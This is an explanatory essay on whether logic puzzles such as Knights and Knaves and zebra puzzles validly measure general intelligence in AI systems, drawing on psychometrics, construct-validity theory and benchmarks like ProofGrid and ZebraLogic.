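# Are simple logic puzzles a valid measure of general intelligence in AI systems?

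## Logic puzzles, general intelligence and what makes a test valid

A logic puzzle is a small problem whose answer follows from stated rules and clues, with little outside knowledge needed. Lewis Carroll published such puzzles in the 1880s, and the logician Raymond Smullyan made one variety famous in the 1970s. AI researchers now use them to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The puzzles are usually part of a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

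People often treat AI systems' scores on logic puzzles as evidence about general intelligence, but they disagree about what the scores show. Some take a high score as a sign that a model can reason in general. Others think that puzzles test only something narrow, that only puzzles unlike anything in the model's training data count, or that failing an easy puzzle reveals more than solving a hard one. Deciding between these views depends on what solving a puzzle involves, what "general intelligence" means, and when a score on one test can support a claim about a much broader ability.

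### Knights, knaves, zebras and syllogisms

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver hears some of them speak and must work out who is which. For example, an island might have two inhabitants, A and B. A says, "We are both knaves," and B stays silent.

Let the letter A stand for the claim that A is a knight, and B for the claim that B is a knight. The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬A means that A is a knave. The sign ∧ means "and", and ↔ means that the two sides are either both true or both false. What A said is then ¬A ∧ ¬B. Knights speak only truths and knaves only falsehoods, so the statement is true exactly when A is a knight:

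A ↔ (¬A ∧ ¬B)

Two inhabitants of two possible types make four cases.

| A | B | "We are both knaves" | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | No: a knight would be lying |
| Knight | Knave | False | No: a knight would be lying |
| Knave | Knight | False | Yes: a knave is lying |
| Knave | Knave | True | No: a knave would be telling the truth |

Only the third row is consistent, so A is a knave and B is a knight. It is quicker to notice that no knight can claim to be a knave. A must therefore be a knave, so the statement is false. That means at least one of them is a knight, and it must be B.

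The solver needs both halves of the rule. Someone who remembered that knights tell the truth but forgot that knaves always lie could not rule out the last row, and would be left with two possible answers. Each extra inhabitant also doubles the number of cases to track, so an island with ten inhabitants has 1,024.

In a zebra puzzle, also known as a logic grid puzzle, only one arrangement of attributes fits all the clues. Suppose a red, a blue and a green house stand in a row, and a cat, a dog and a zebra each live in a different one. The red house is immediately to the left of the blue one, which is in the middle. The dog lives in the blue house and the zebra lives in the green one, so the zebra is on the right and the cat is on the left. The classic version has five houses and five kinds of attribute, which allow about 25 billion arrangements if the clues are ignored.

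A syllogism is smaller still and has only two premises and a conclusion. In one of Lewis Carroll's, "Some greyhounds are not fat" follows from "No fat creatures run well" and "Some greyhounds run well". The argument would be just as valid if it were about invented animals, because its validity doesn't depend on facts about greyhounds.

All these puzzles state their rules in full, have a clear goal and (when well made) have a single right answer that a computer can check. These features make them convenient for testing and easy to score, but also unlike most of the problems people want intelligence for.

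### Meanings of "general intelligence"

The oldest technical meaning of general intelligence is statistical. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises these positive correlations, and a test's loading is how strongly it relates to that factor. According to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one such dimension typically captures 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. For example, if ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the first dimension captures (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the total variation.

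Psychologists have never agreed on what explains the statistic. Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the pattern in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single mental capacity that would explain the pattern. The first could exist without the second if, for example, different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. John Horn, a leading researcher on human abilities, rejected *g* as a statistical abstraction. His colleague John B. Carroll defended it, but even he left open whether *g* was "merely a mathematical artifact", in a remark quoted in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*.

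The general factor, *g*, describes differences within a group of test-takers. It is calculated from many test-takers' scores, so a single person or AI system can have a position on it but not a general factor of its own. If every system in a group scored full marks on every test, there would be no variation to summarise. Krakauer and others have run this kind of calculation on language models instead of people.

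In debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), people more often use "general intelligence" to mean breadth of competence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten domains, including knowledge, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed, and give each domain 10 points out of 100. Deduction, part of the reasoning domain, is worth 2 points. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0 on deduction and 27 overall. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 2 on deduction and 57 overall. Newer models have overtaken both, but on this scale a system that solved every logic puzzle would still gain only 2 points for doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable, but only a very unusual one would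 let deduction determine the total.

General intelligence can also mean learning efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at an unfamiliar task. The AI researcher François Chollet defends this definition because, he argues, a system with enough training data can become skilled at a task without any general ability to reason.

Systems can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. A group of weak systems can have a strong general factor, provided that the less weak ones are better at everything. A system could be broadly competent because its developers trained it on everything, and still learn slowly. If general intelligence means *g*, the validity of puzzles depends on whether puzzle scores rise and fall with other scores across many systems. If it means breadth, puzzles are only one of many kinds of task to test. If it means learning efficiency, a solved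 puzzle is weak evidence until it is clear how much the system had practiced on similar puzzles.

### Where deduction sits among human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model of human abilities most widely accepted by psychologists, has three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow abilities, such as deduction, associative memory or quickly scanning a picture for a path. The middle layer contains broad abilities, including working memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* counts 17 of these. The top layer contains only the general factor.

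Deduction belongs in the bottom layer, alongside induction and quantitative reasoning. All three fall under fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge or habits. This placement comes from Carroll's reanalysis of about 450 sets of test data. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell, 2017) quotes his description of the deductive factor, which is involved when people "start from stated premises, rules, or conditions" and reason step by step to a conclusion that follows from them. That is close to a definition of a logic puzzle, and Carroll listed syllogisms among the most characteristic tests of the factor.

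So a logic puzzle begins two layers below general intelligence. How well a puzzle score measures general intelligence depends on how strongly the layers are correlated, and in people they are correlated fairly strongly. Kyllonen and colleagues cite research finding that fluid ability and *g* are essentially the same thing, or very highly correlated. This is probably the best support from human psychology for drawing broad conclusions from puzzle scores.

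The same article also gives reasons for caution. Psychologists consider the best measures of fluid ability to be number series and Raven's progressive matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes. Both are inductive because the test-taker has to discover the rule, whereas Knights and Knaves provides the rules and tests only deduction. Many researchers use Raven's matrices as their only measure of fluid ability, but Kyllonen and colleagues advise against it. Their advice should apply even more strongly to a test that covers only deduction.

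Fluid reasoning is, by definition, reasoning about *new* problems. A person who has done a hundred zebra puzzles and draws up the usual grid without thinking is no longer showing much of it, even if the answers are perfect. CHC theory also describes human minds, but Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends it as a starting point for language models because people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would of a person. He accepts that the structure of abilities may turn out to be different in machines.

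### The vocabulary of validity

Suppose a researcher writes a program to generate 200 Knights and Knaves puzzles, tests several dozen models on them and publishes the results under the heading "deductive reasoning". What would justify that heading?

Researchers can't observe deductive reasoning directly; they see only right and wrong answers. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such an unobserved quality a *construct*, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *Construct validity* is the degree to which the scores reflect the intended construct. In the example, it depends on how far higher scores reflect better deduction rather than something else that helps on this test. Benchmark builders often don't address this question. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model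 benchmarks and found that 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

A test has *content validity* when its items are a fair sample of the whole range the tester is interested in. If all 200 puzzles have two inhabitants who only accuse each other of lying, they are a poor sample even of Knights and Knaves puzzles. Puzzles have an advantage here because a generator can define the full range exactly and draw from it at random, which is impossible for a test of, say, legal judgement.

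*Criterion validity* is the degree to which scores predict an outcome that matters outside the test. For example, a company might want a model that finds contradictions in contracts. If models with higher puzzle scores also find more contradictions, the puzzle test has criterion validity for that purpose, whatever ability it measures. Human testing suggests that puzzle scores would predict performance on messier work only modestly. In some tasks, people manage a simulated system, such as a shirt factory with 24 interlinked variables, and must work out how wages, prices and sales affect one another. Kyllonen and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 samples with over 13,000 people, which found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance on such tasks. The correlation was 0.34 for the versions with many variables.

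*Convergent validity* means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct. Models that do well on Knights and Knaves should also do well on zebra puzzles and syllogisms. If they do not, the 200 puzzles measure something more specific than deduction. *Discriminant validity* means that scores do not correlate strongly with things outside the construct, such as spelling ability. Some correlation with spelling is expected, because a general factor makes nearly all abilities correlate to some extent, but it should be clearly weaker than the correlation with other deductive tasks.

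A test suffers from *construct underrepresentation* when it covers only part of what it claims to measure. The 200 puzzles might be a decent test of deduction, but as a test of "reasoning" they would leave out induction and planning. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. For example, a model may correctly work out that A is a knave but lose the point because it wrote a sentence where the scoring program expected a list. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks in their review required a specific output format, which can itself add difficulty. Prior exposure can instead raise scores, because a model that saw the same puzzles in training can do well without deducing anything. Cronbach and Meehl described a version of this problem in 1955, pointing out that if students often misread the questions in a mathematics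 test, a low score no longer means what it seemed to mean.

Validity is "a matter of degree", as the psychologist Samuel Messick (1990) put it in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, and we can sometimes put rough limits on the degree. Cronbach and Meehl did so for an imaginary test of creativity, and the same calculation works for puzzles. Suppose that puzzle scores correlate at 0.40 with a test that measures only how well models follow output formats. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in puzzle scores between models has nothing to do with deduction. Suppose the scores also correlate at 0.60 with an independent and fairly good measure of deduction. Squaring that gives a tentative lower limit of 36%. Deduction would then account for between 36% and 84% of that variation, a wide but still informative range.

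### Rival accounts of what validation requires

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. The researcher with the 200 puzzles would first have to set out such a network, stating for instance that deduction should correlate with working memory and with skill at syllogisms, and then check whether the scores fit it. Repeated mismatches would refute the claim. Cronbach and Meehl also adopted the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's way of judging the effects of coaching. If coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the scores improve, it was a poor measure.

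Messick, and later Michael Kane, argued that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from test scores, not to the test itself. The same puzzle score may justify the conclusion that a model can handle seating plans but not the conclusion that it is intelligent, and anyone who draws either conclusion needs an argument to support it. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick included the social consequences of using the scores, so a firm that chose its legal software by puzzle score would have to defend that use as well.

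Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) thought all this too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, they argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. To validate a puzzle test this way, researchers would have to find something in the models that can properly be called deductive ability and show that more of it produces more right answers, since even large correlations would not be enough.

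Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He argues that Borsboom's standard is out of reach for now, because researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and nothing that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means. That seems right as a description of what researchers can do today, but preferring Cronbach and Meehl's account has a drawback. Correlations between test scores can have many causes, including shared training data, and Borsboom's standard requires researchers to rule those out. The disagreement matters less for a researcher who has only a puzzle score, because that alone doesn't meet any of the three standards.

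### From a score to general intelligence

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that anyone who presents a test as a measure of a construct needs a rigorous chain of inference. For logic puzzles and general intelligence, the chain looks like this:

score → skill at this puzzle type → deductive reasoning → reasoning → general intelligence

The further a claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Little more evidence is needed to claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but far more is needed to claim that it has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning. Each arrow in the puzzle chain is a step of this kind, and evidence for one arrow does not support the next.

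A test score is a good measure of a model's skill at a type of puzzle only if the puzzles are a representative sample, the answer format is fair and there is some assurance against contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the model's training data. The test also needs enough puzzles to make the score precise. A score of 80% on 200 puzzles has a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way.

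Skill at Knights and Knaves is evidence of deductive reasoning only if the model also succeeds on zebra puzzles, syllogisms and other deductive tasks that look very different, because a model, like a person, might have learned a routine that works for Knights and Knaves and little else. Showing that a model can reason in general also requires results on other kinds of problem, above all induction and planning, which deductive puzzles don't test, however many the model solves.

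Depending on how general intelligence is defined, the last arrow might require a high loading on a general factor across many systems, competence in a long list of abilities, including memory and vision, or proof that the system learns unfamiliar tasks quickly.

The doubts about each step also compound. Suppose, generously, that each of the four steps has an 80% chance of being sound if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are sound is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the argument from puzzle score to general intelligence would be more likely than not to contain an unsound step.

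## The case for logic puzzles as a measure of general reasoning

People have long taken success at logic problems as a sign of general intelligence. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, which many historians call the first artificial intelligence program. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Trying every possible sequence of steps would have taken far too long, so the program worked backwards from each theorem and used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. Newell and Simon believed people solve problems in much the same way.

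They designed their next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957, to use a single method on many kinds of problem. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something blocked the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the solver must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The most important difference from the goal is that the largest disc is on the wrong peg. The smaller discs are in its way, so moving them becomes a new goal. The same method worked on logic proofs, integrals and river-crossing puzzles.

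Newell and Simon drew a broad conclusion from such successes, arguing in 1976 that a physical system for manipulating symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The General Problem Solver was weaker evidence for this than it looked, because a person first had to describe each problem in the right form, listing the possible actions and the differences that each would reduce. Much of the hard thinking went into that description. Part of this objection doesn't apply to language models, since they can start from a puzzle in ordinary English.

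### Why abstract problems might make good tests

The main argument for logic puzzles today is that they make good tests. Few people still defend them on the grounds that minds work like the General Problem Solver. Memorised knowledge is little help with abstract problems, a computer can check the answers, and testers can generate unlimited new problems at any difficulty. A high score is then hard to explain without a real ability to deduce. Mathematics, science and law all depend on deduction, so that ability should be useful almost everywhere.

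*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the contrast between fluid intelligence and crystallised intelligence, which is the knowledge and know-how that people build up over time. Suppose a model has to decide whether two colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Two colours are enough unless the network contains a loop with an odd number of points, and a model that remembers this theorem and spots such a loop can answer with hardly any reasoning. If the problem involves only the letters A, B and C and the rules of logic, there is much less to remember.

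Arkoudas and Batzoglou also object to marking only the final answer, as most mathematics benchmarks do, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They cite a 2025 analysis of 455 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for three other models the figure was zero. Newer models write far better proofs than these early reasoning models did, but a final answer still doesn't show how a model reached it. Simple puzzles have the same weakness, since a model that guesses on a Knights and Knaves puzzle with two inhabitants will be right a quarter of the time.

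### ProofGrid

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark, ProofGrid, scores proofs instead of answers. In its 15 tasks, models write proofs, check them for errors and fill in missing parts. Many of the tasks use NDL, a proof language small enough for its rules to fit in a short prompt. For example, given "if A then B" and "not B", a model could prove "not A" by supposing A, deriving B, and rejecting the supposition because B contradicts "not B". The model must write out each step and name the rule it uses. A program then checks that the step follows from the premises, the current suppositions and the earlier steps.

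The benchmark evaluation covered 24 models released between late 2024 and early 2026. The easiest writing task has 400 problems, and three quarters of them use at most three letters, so they have at most eight combinations of true and false. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 99% of these, and GPT-4o proved 15%. No model mastered the benchmark's hardest tasks.

ProofGrid also separates models that score similarly on other benchmarks. On MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. On ProofGrid's easiest proof-writing task, they scored 35%, 94% and 49%, respectively. This wide spread is useful, but it doesn't show that differences in reasoning cause it, because some models may just be better at picking up a new notation.

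Arkoudas and Batzoglou can partly measure this, because they marked every proof in that task twice, once with a strict checker and once with a lenient one. In NDL, "P and Q and R" means "P and (Q and R)", so its left half is P. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sound plan but took the left half to be "P and Q", and the strict checker rejected the whole proof. The lenient checker repairs or overlooks such slips and stops only at a serious logical error. Scores were 19 percentage points higher on average with the lenient checker, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 60% to 94%.

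It isn't obvious which score better measures reasoning. If the test is meant to measure the ability to find a valid argument, the slips add variance unrelated to that ability, and it is right to ignore them, as the forgiving checker does. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that the rules are few and the prompt includes examples, so failing to follow the rules is arguably a failure of general reasoning too. Even when a machine does all the marking, people still have to decide what counts as a mistake, and here that decision changed one model's score by 34 points.

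Their most striking example is o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. It scored 99.5% on that year's AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, although OpenAI let it use a Python interpreter. On ProofGrid it consistently came in the bottom half of the 24 models, but most of the models above it were newer, and on the easiest writing task it tied for 13th with 57%. A fairer comparison is with o3, which OpenAI released on the same day. o4-mini did slightly better than o3 on the AIME but worse on that writing task, where o3 scored 80%, and much worse on a harder one, where o4-mini scored 6% and o3 scored 22%.

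Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that contest mathematics rewards stored knowledge and that abstract proofs come closer to pure reasoning. They add that ProofGrid better matches the experience of users who find that high benchmark scores often don't carry over to real work. This match would be evidence of criterion validity if someone had measured it, but they offer it only as an impression. Another possible explanation for the AIME result is that the test can't show which of two models is better when both score close to 100%.

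Models often write a proof step that doesn't follow, then correctly reject the same step when they see it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and report high levels of it even in the best models. A test that marked only final answers would miss it. People also make mistakes that they would notice in someone else's work, so this doesn't prove that the models can't reason. But it means that writing valid steps and recognising them are partly separate skills, and a score for one may be a poor guide to the other.

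In ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou defend the use of hard proofs, not basic puzzles, to measure reasoning, which they don't equate with the whole of intelligence. They leave out Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi because simple algorithms solve them. They also leave out the task of finding a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of statements, because standard software does it. Knights and Knaves is exactly that task, and zebra puzzles are easy to put into the same form.

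They prefer proofs because, they say, no standard algorithm writes them, but this claim is too strong for the easiest problems. In the 1930s the logician László Kalmár showed how to turn the truth table of any valid formula into a proof, one row at a time. The proofs are long and clumsy, and each extra letter in the formula doubles the number of rows, but a formula with three letters has only eight. An easy proof therefore differs from a puzzle only in degree.

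### ZebraLogic and the control of difficulty

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) argue in *ZebraLogic* that zebra puzzles isolate logic from knowledge of any subject while using skills that people need for planning, scheduling and allocating resources. Their puzzle-generating program starts with a random solution and lists clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one by one, using a solver to check that only one solution still fits, until it can't remove any more.

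A puzzle's size sets its difficulty. N houses allow N! arrangements of each attribute (N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1), so M attributes allow (N!)^M arrangements before the clues rule any out. That is 4 arrangements for two houses with two attributes and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 sizes from two-by-two to six-by-six. In the first results, for models from 2024 and early 2025, scores fell steeply as the puzzles grew.

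| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Over 10 billion | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| All puzzles | 81.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% | 31.7% |

Lin and colleagues called this the "curse of complexity" and suspected an inherent limit in the models of the time. But in July 2025 Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported a score of 95.0% for one of its models. A fifth of the puzzles have more than 10 billion arrangements, so the model must have solved at least three quarters of those, even if all its mistakes were among them. The official leaderboard is out of date. Its best score was still 91.7% in June 2026, from a model released in January 2025, according to *From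 Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026).

The original puzzles are therefore close to saturation, the point at which most systems score near the maximum and a test no longer separates them. A defender of puzzles can reply that bigger ones are easy to make. Skaisgiris and colleagues made puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes, the largest of which have about 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements.

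The number of possible arrangements is only a rough guide to a puzzle's difficulty. A puzzle can have billions of arrangements and still be solved by a series of simple deductions. Lin and colleagues therefore also count conflicts, the number of times a solver reaches a contradiction and has to go back. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) describes a harder set of zebra puzzles with about as many arrangements as the originals but many more conflicts.

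Irrelevant clues can also make a puzzle harder. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) added five to each puzzle, such as the statement that the handball player knows that snails are molluscs. On puzzles with four objects and five attributes, this lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-mini by 15 ± 7 points. The model solved 42% of these puzzles, compared with 88% of ZebraLogic puzzles of roughly similar size. The 15-point drop is only about a third of that gap, although Bruun and Smart attribute the whole gap to the irrelevant clues. Puzzles of the same nominal size can evidently differ greatly in difficulty when different programs generate them, so comparing scores across programs is risky.

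Large puzzles also require models to write more, which can distort the results. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited models to 4,096 tokens, or word fragments, when they tested them on ZebraLogic without a solver. Under this limit, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons at length solved 35.5% of the puzzles, and a version that answers more directly solved 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning confused the model. It may instead have run out of tokens, since OpenAI's o1-preview used an average of over 5,300 reasoning tokens per puzzle in Lin and colleagues' tests. Arkoudas and Batzoglou keep their own problems short to avoid this kind of ambiguity.

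Puzzles are convenient for training for the same reasons they are convenient for testing. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used a solver to check a model's reasoning during training and rewarded valid steps that added something new. This raised scores on ZebraLogic by up to 49.7 points, and accuracy on Knights and Knaves reached 93.1%. A tester who generates a new puzzle can be fairly sure that a model has not memorised the answer, but the model may still have practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

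### From deduction to general ability

Even a perfect test of deduction would reveal general ability only if deduction is much of what makes other problems hard. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that more reasoning is deductive than people think, though they don't claim that all of it is. Suppose a scientist fits a straight line to some measurements and uses it to predict the next one. Both the line and the prediction follow by deduction once the scientist has assumed that the relationship is roughly linear, that new cases will resemble old ones, and that the best line is the one with the smallest errors. The process looks like induction because the prediction goes beyond the data.

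Deduction can be part of nearly all reasoning and still be a small part of the difficulty, so its prevalence is weak support for using logic puzzles as a measure of general reasoning. This is the weakest step in the case for puzzles. Those who argue that deduction is so widespread accept that the uncertainty lies in the choice of assumptions. If they are right, the difficulty lies there too, and a logic puzzle supplies all its assumptions in advance. In law, for example, if a park bans vehicles and an electric scooter is a vehicle, it takes one easy step to conclude that the park bans electric scooters. The lawyers will argue about whether a scooter is a vehicle. The General Problem Solver had a similar limitation, since it could start only after a person had set up the problem.

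ProofGrid also falls short of a standard that Arkoudas and Batzoglou apply to another test, because it covers only the deductive part of fluid reasoning. They criticise ARC-AGI, in which the solver infers a hidden rule from examples of coloured grids, for covering only the inductive part.

The evidence from other tests is hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues found that models rank similarly on ZebraLogic, mathematics problems and a programming test, which they take as a sign that logical reasoning correlates with other kinds of reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that o4-mini did far better at contest mathematics than at proofs, which they take as a sign that their test is purer. If a logic test can be supported by either agreement or disagreement with mathematics scores, almost any result could count as success. Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, researchers guard against this by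 stating the expected relationships first. Mathematics and programming problems also resemble puzzles in having clear goals and checkable answers, so agreement with them would be weak evidence of how well models handle messier work.

Qwen's published results include five models with scores on both ZebraLogic and ARC-AGI. The models rank in the same order on both tests, as we would expect if the scores depended on a shared ability. But most scored much lower on ARC-AGI. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, scored 89.0% on ZebraLogic and 13.3% on ARC-AGI. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o by 31 points on ZebraLogic but by only 0.2 points on ARC-AGI.

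## The case for logic puzzles as narrow checks

People who regard puzzles as narrow checks aren't surprised that Kimi K2 does well on ZebraLogic and badly on ARC-AGI. To them, the ZebraLogic score means that the model is good at zebra puzzles. Anyone who wants to know about its induction, planning or grasp of contract law has to test those separately. They think a score on one type of puzzle supports a conclusion about that type and little more, though they accept that language models may well be able to reason and that puzzles may well be useful.

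### Why one task can't stand for reasoning

Freiesleben gives the view a philosophical basis by applying Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a network of relations to the word "reasoning". Good reasoners tend to continue number sequences correctly, follow syllogisms, plan several moves ahead and have good working memories. "Reasoning" refers to this whole pattern, so it would be the wrong word for what a model does if the model solved syllogisms but failed at everything else in the pattern.

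Researchers often start by building a benchmark for some large ability, such as reasoning or morality, which psychologists consider bad practice. Freiesleben would have them work in a different order:

1. Draw up the network. List the tasks that make up reasoning, give each a weight, and state how reasoning should relate to other abilities. It should rise with working memory, for example, and be independent of emotional intelligence.
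2. Build a test for each task. Two independently built tests of the same task should agree closely. If someone will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should also predict how well models do that.
3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, test many models, and compare the correlations with the expected ones.
4. Resolve any conflicts by changing the tests or the network.

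A zebra puzzle test belongs in step 2, and a researcher who publishes its results as a "reasoning" score has skipped steps 1 and 3. Step 4 is the hardest, because either the tests or the network could be causing a mismatch. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. Changing the network also changes what "reasoning" means, so two laboratories with different networks could publish reasoning scores that measure different things.

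All this is a lot of work, but less than it would be with people, because psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers to sit dozens of tests, while a language model can take as many as the researcher can pay for.

### What benchmark builders do

Common practice is far from this. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. A team of 29 experts read the 522, kept 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. When two experts read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

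Reasoning benchmarks made up 18.5% of those reviewed. Generated logic puzzles would do better than most benchmarks on some of the reviewers' criteria and worse on others.

| Good practice | Share of benchmarks | Generated logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | Easy for "zebra puzzles", hard for "reasoning" |
| Choosing at least some items at random | 17.1% | Easy, because the generator does it |
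| Reporting uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% | Easy, because new puzzles cost almost nothing |
| Comparing results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | Takes extra work |
| Using complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | Practically impossible |

At least 27% of the benchmarks drew some of their items from whatever data was easily available, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam where calculators are banned, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how well it handles harder numbers.

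Based on the faults they found, they recommend that benchmark builders define what they are measuring, measure nothing else, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and explain why the benchmark is valid.

The reviewers judged a benchmark paper's conclusions consistent with its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. Overstatement seems to come mostly from the definitions, about half of which are contested, and from how readers later interpret the scores. Bean and colleagues take the narrow view of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

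### From "solves zebra puzzles" to "reasons"

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a way to work out how much evidence such a step needs. They ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook questions, or something abstract, such as reasoning. They also ask whether the test measured that same thing and, if not, whether the test predicts it directly or only through some abstract ability. Their main example is a set of graduate-level science questions, but the same approach breaks the claim "this model solves zebra puzzles, therefore it reasons" into smaller claims that each need their own evidence.

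| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model can solve other puzzles from this generator | The test puzzles cover the full range of sizes and clue types (content validity) |
| It can solve zebra puzzles in general | Scores hold up when the wording, topic or source of the puzzles changes (external validity) |
| It can solve practical problems with a similar structure, such as staff rotas | Models with higher puzzle scores produce better rotas (criterion validity) |
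| It can reason | The test covers the parts of reasoning, agrees with other reasoning tests, and doesn't mainly reflect something else, such as familiarity with puzzles (construct validity) |
| People should act on the claim that it can reason | Decisions based on the score turn out well (consequential validity) |

A good puzzle generator provides most of the evidence for the first claim. The second is weaker because irrelevant clues substantially lowered o3-mini's score in Bruun and Smart's tests. For the third, Lin and colleagues argue that scheduling uses the same skills as zebra puzzles. Their argument is a reason to test models on rotas, but it can't replace the test. The fourth claim fails because zebra puzzles involve no induction.

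A test that can't support the fourth claim may still support the first three. Salaudeen and colleagues stress this, and they also think the evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A claim about a model's reasoning needs strong evidence if a hospital will rely on the model to decide which patients to treat first, and much less if the model will only play puzzle games.

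### Profiles instead of a single score

Published scores rarely reflect these distinctions. The benchmark LiveBench groups its tasks into categories such as mathematics, coding and reasoning. In the 2024 version, the reasoning category included zebra puzzles, a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, and questions about shapes in space. A model's reasoning score was its average across the few tasks in that category.

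In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, five are for kinds of knowledge, and two are for how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. A question that asks what follows from four premises such as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might get a 4 for logical reasoning and a 0 for understanding other minds.

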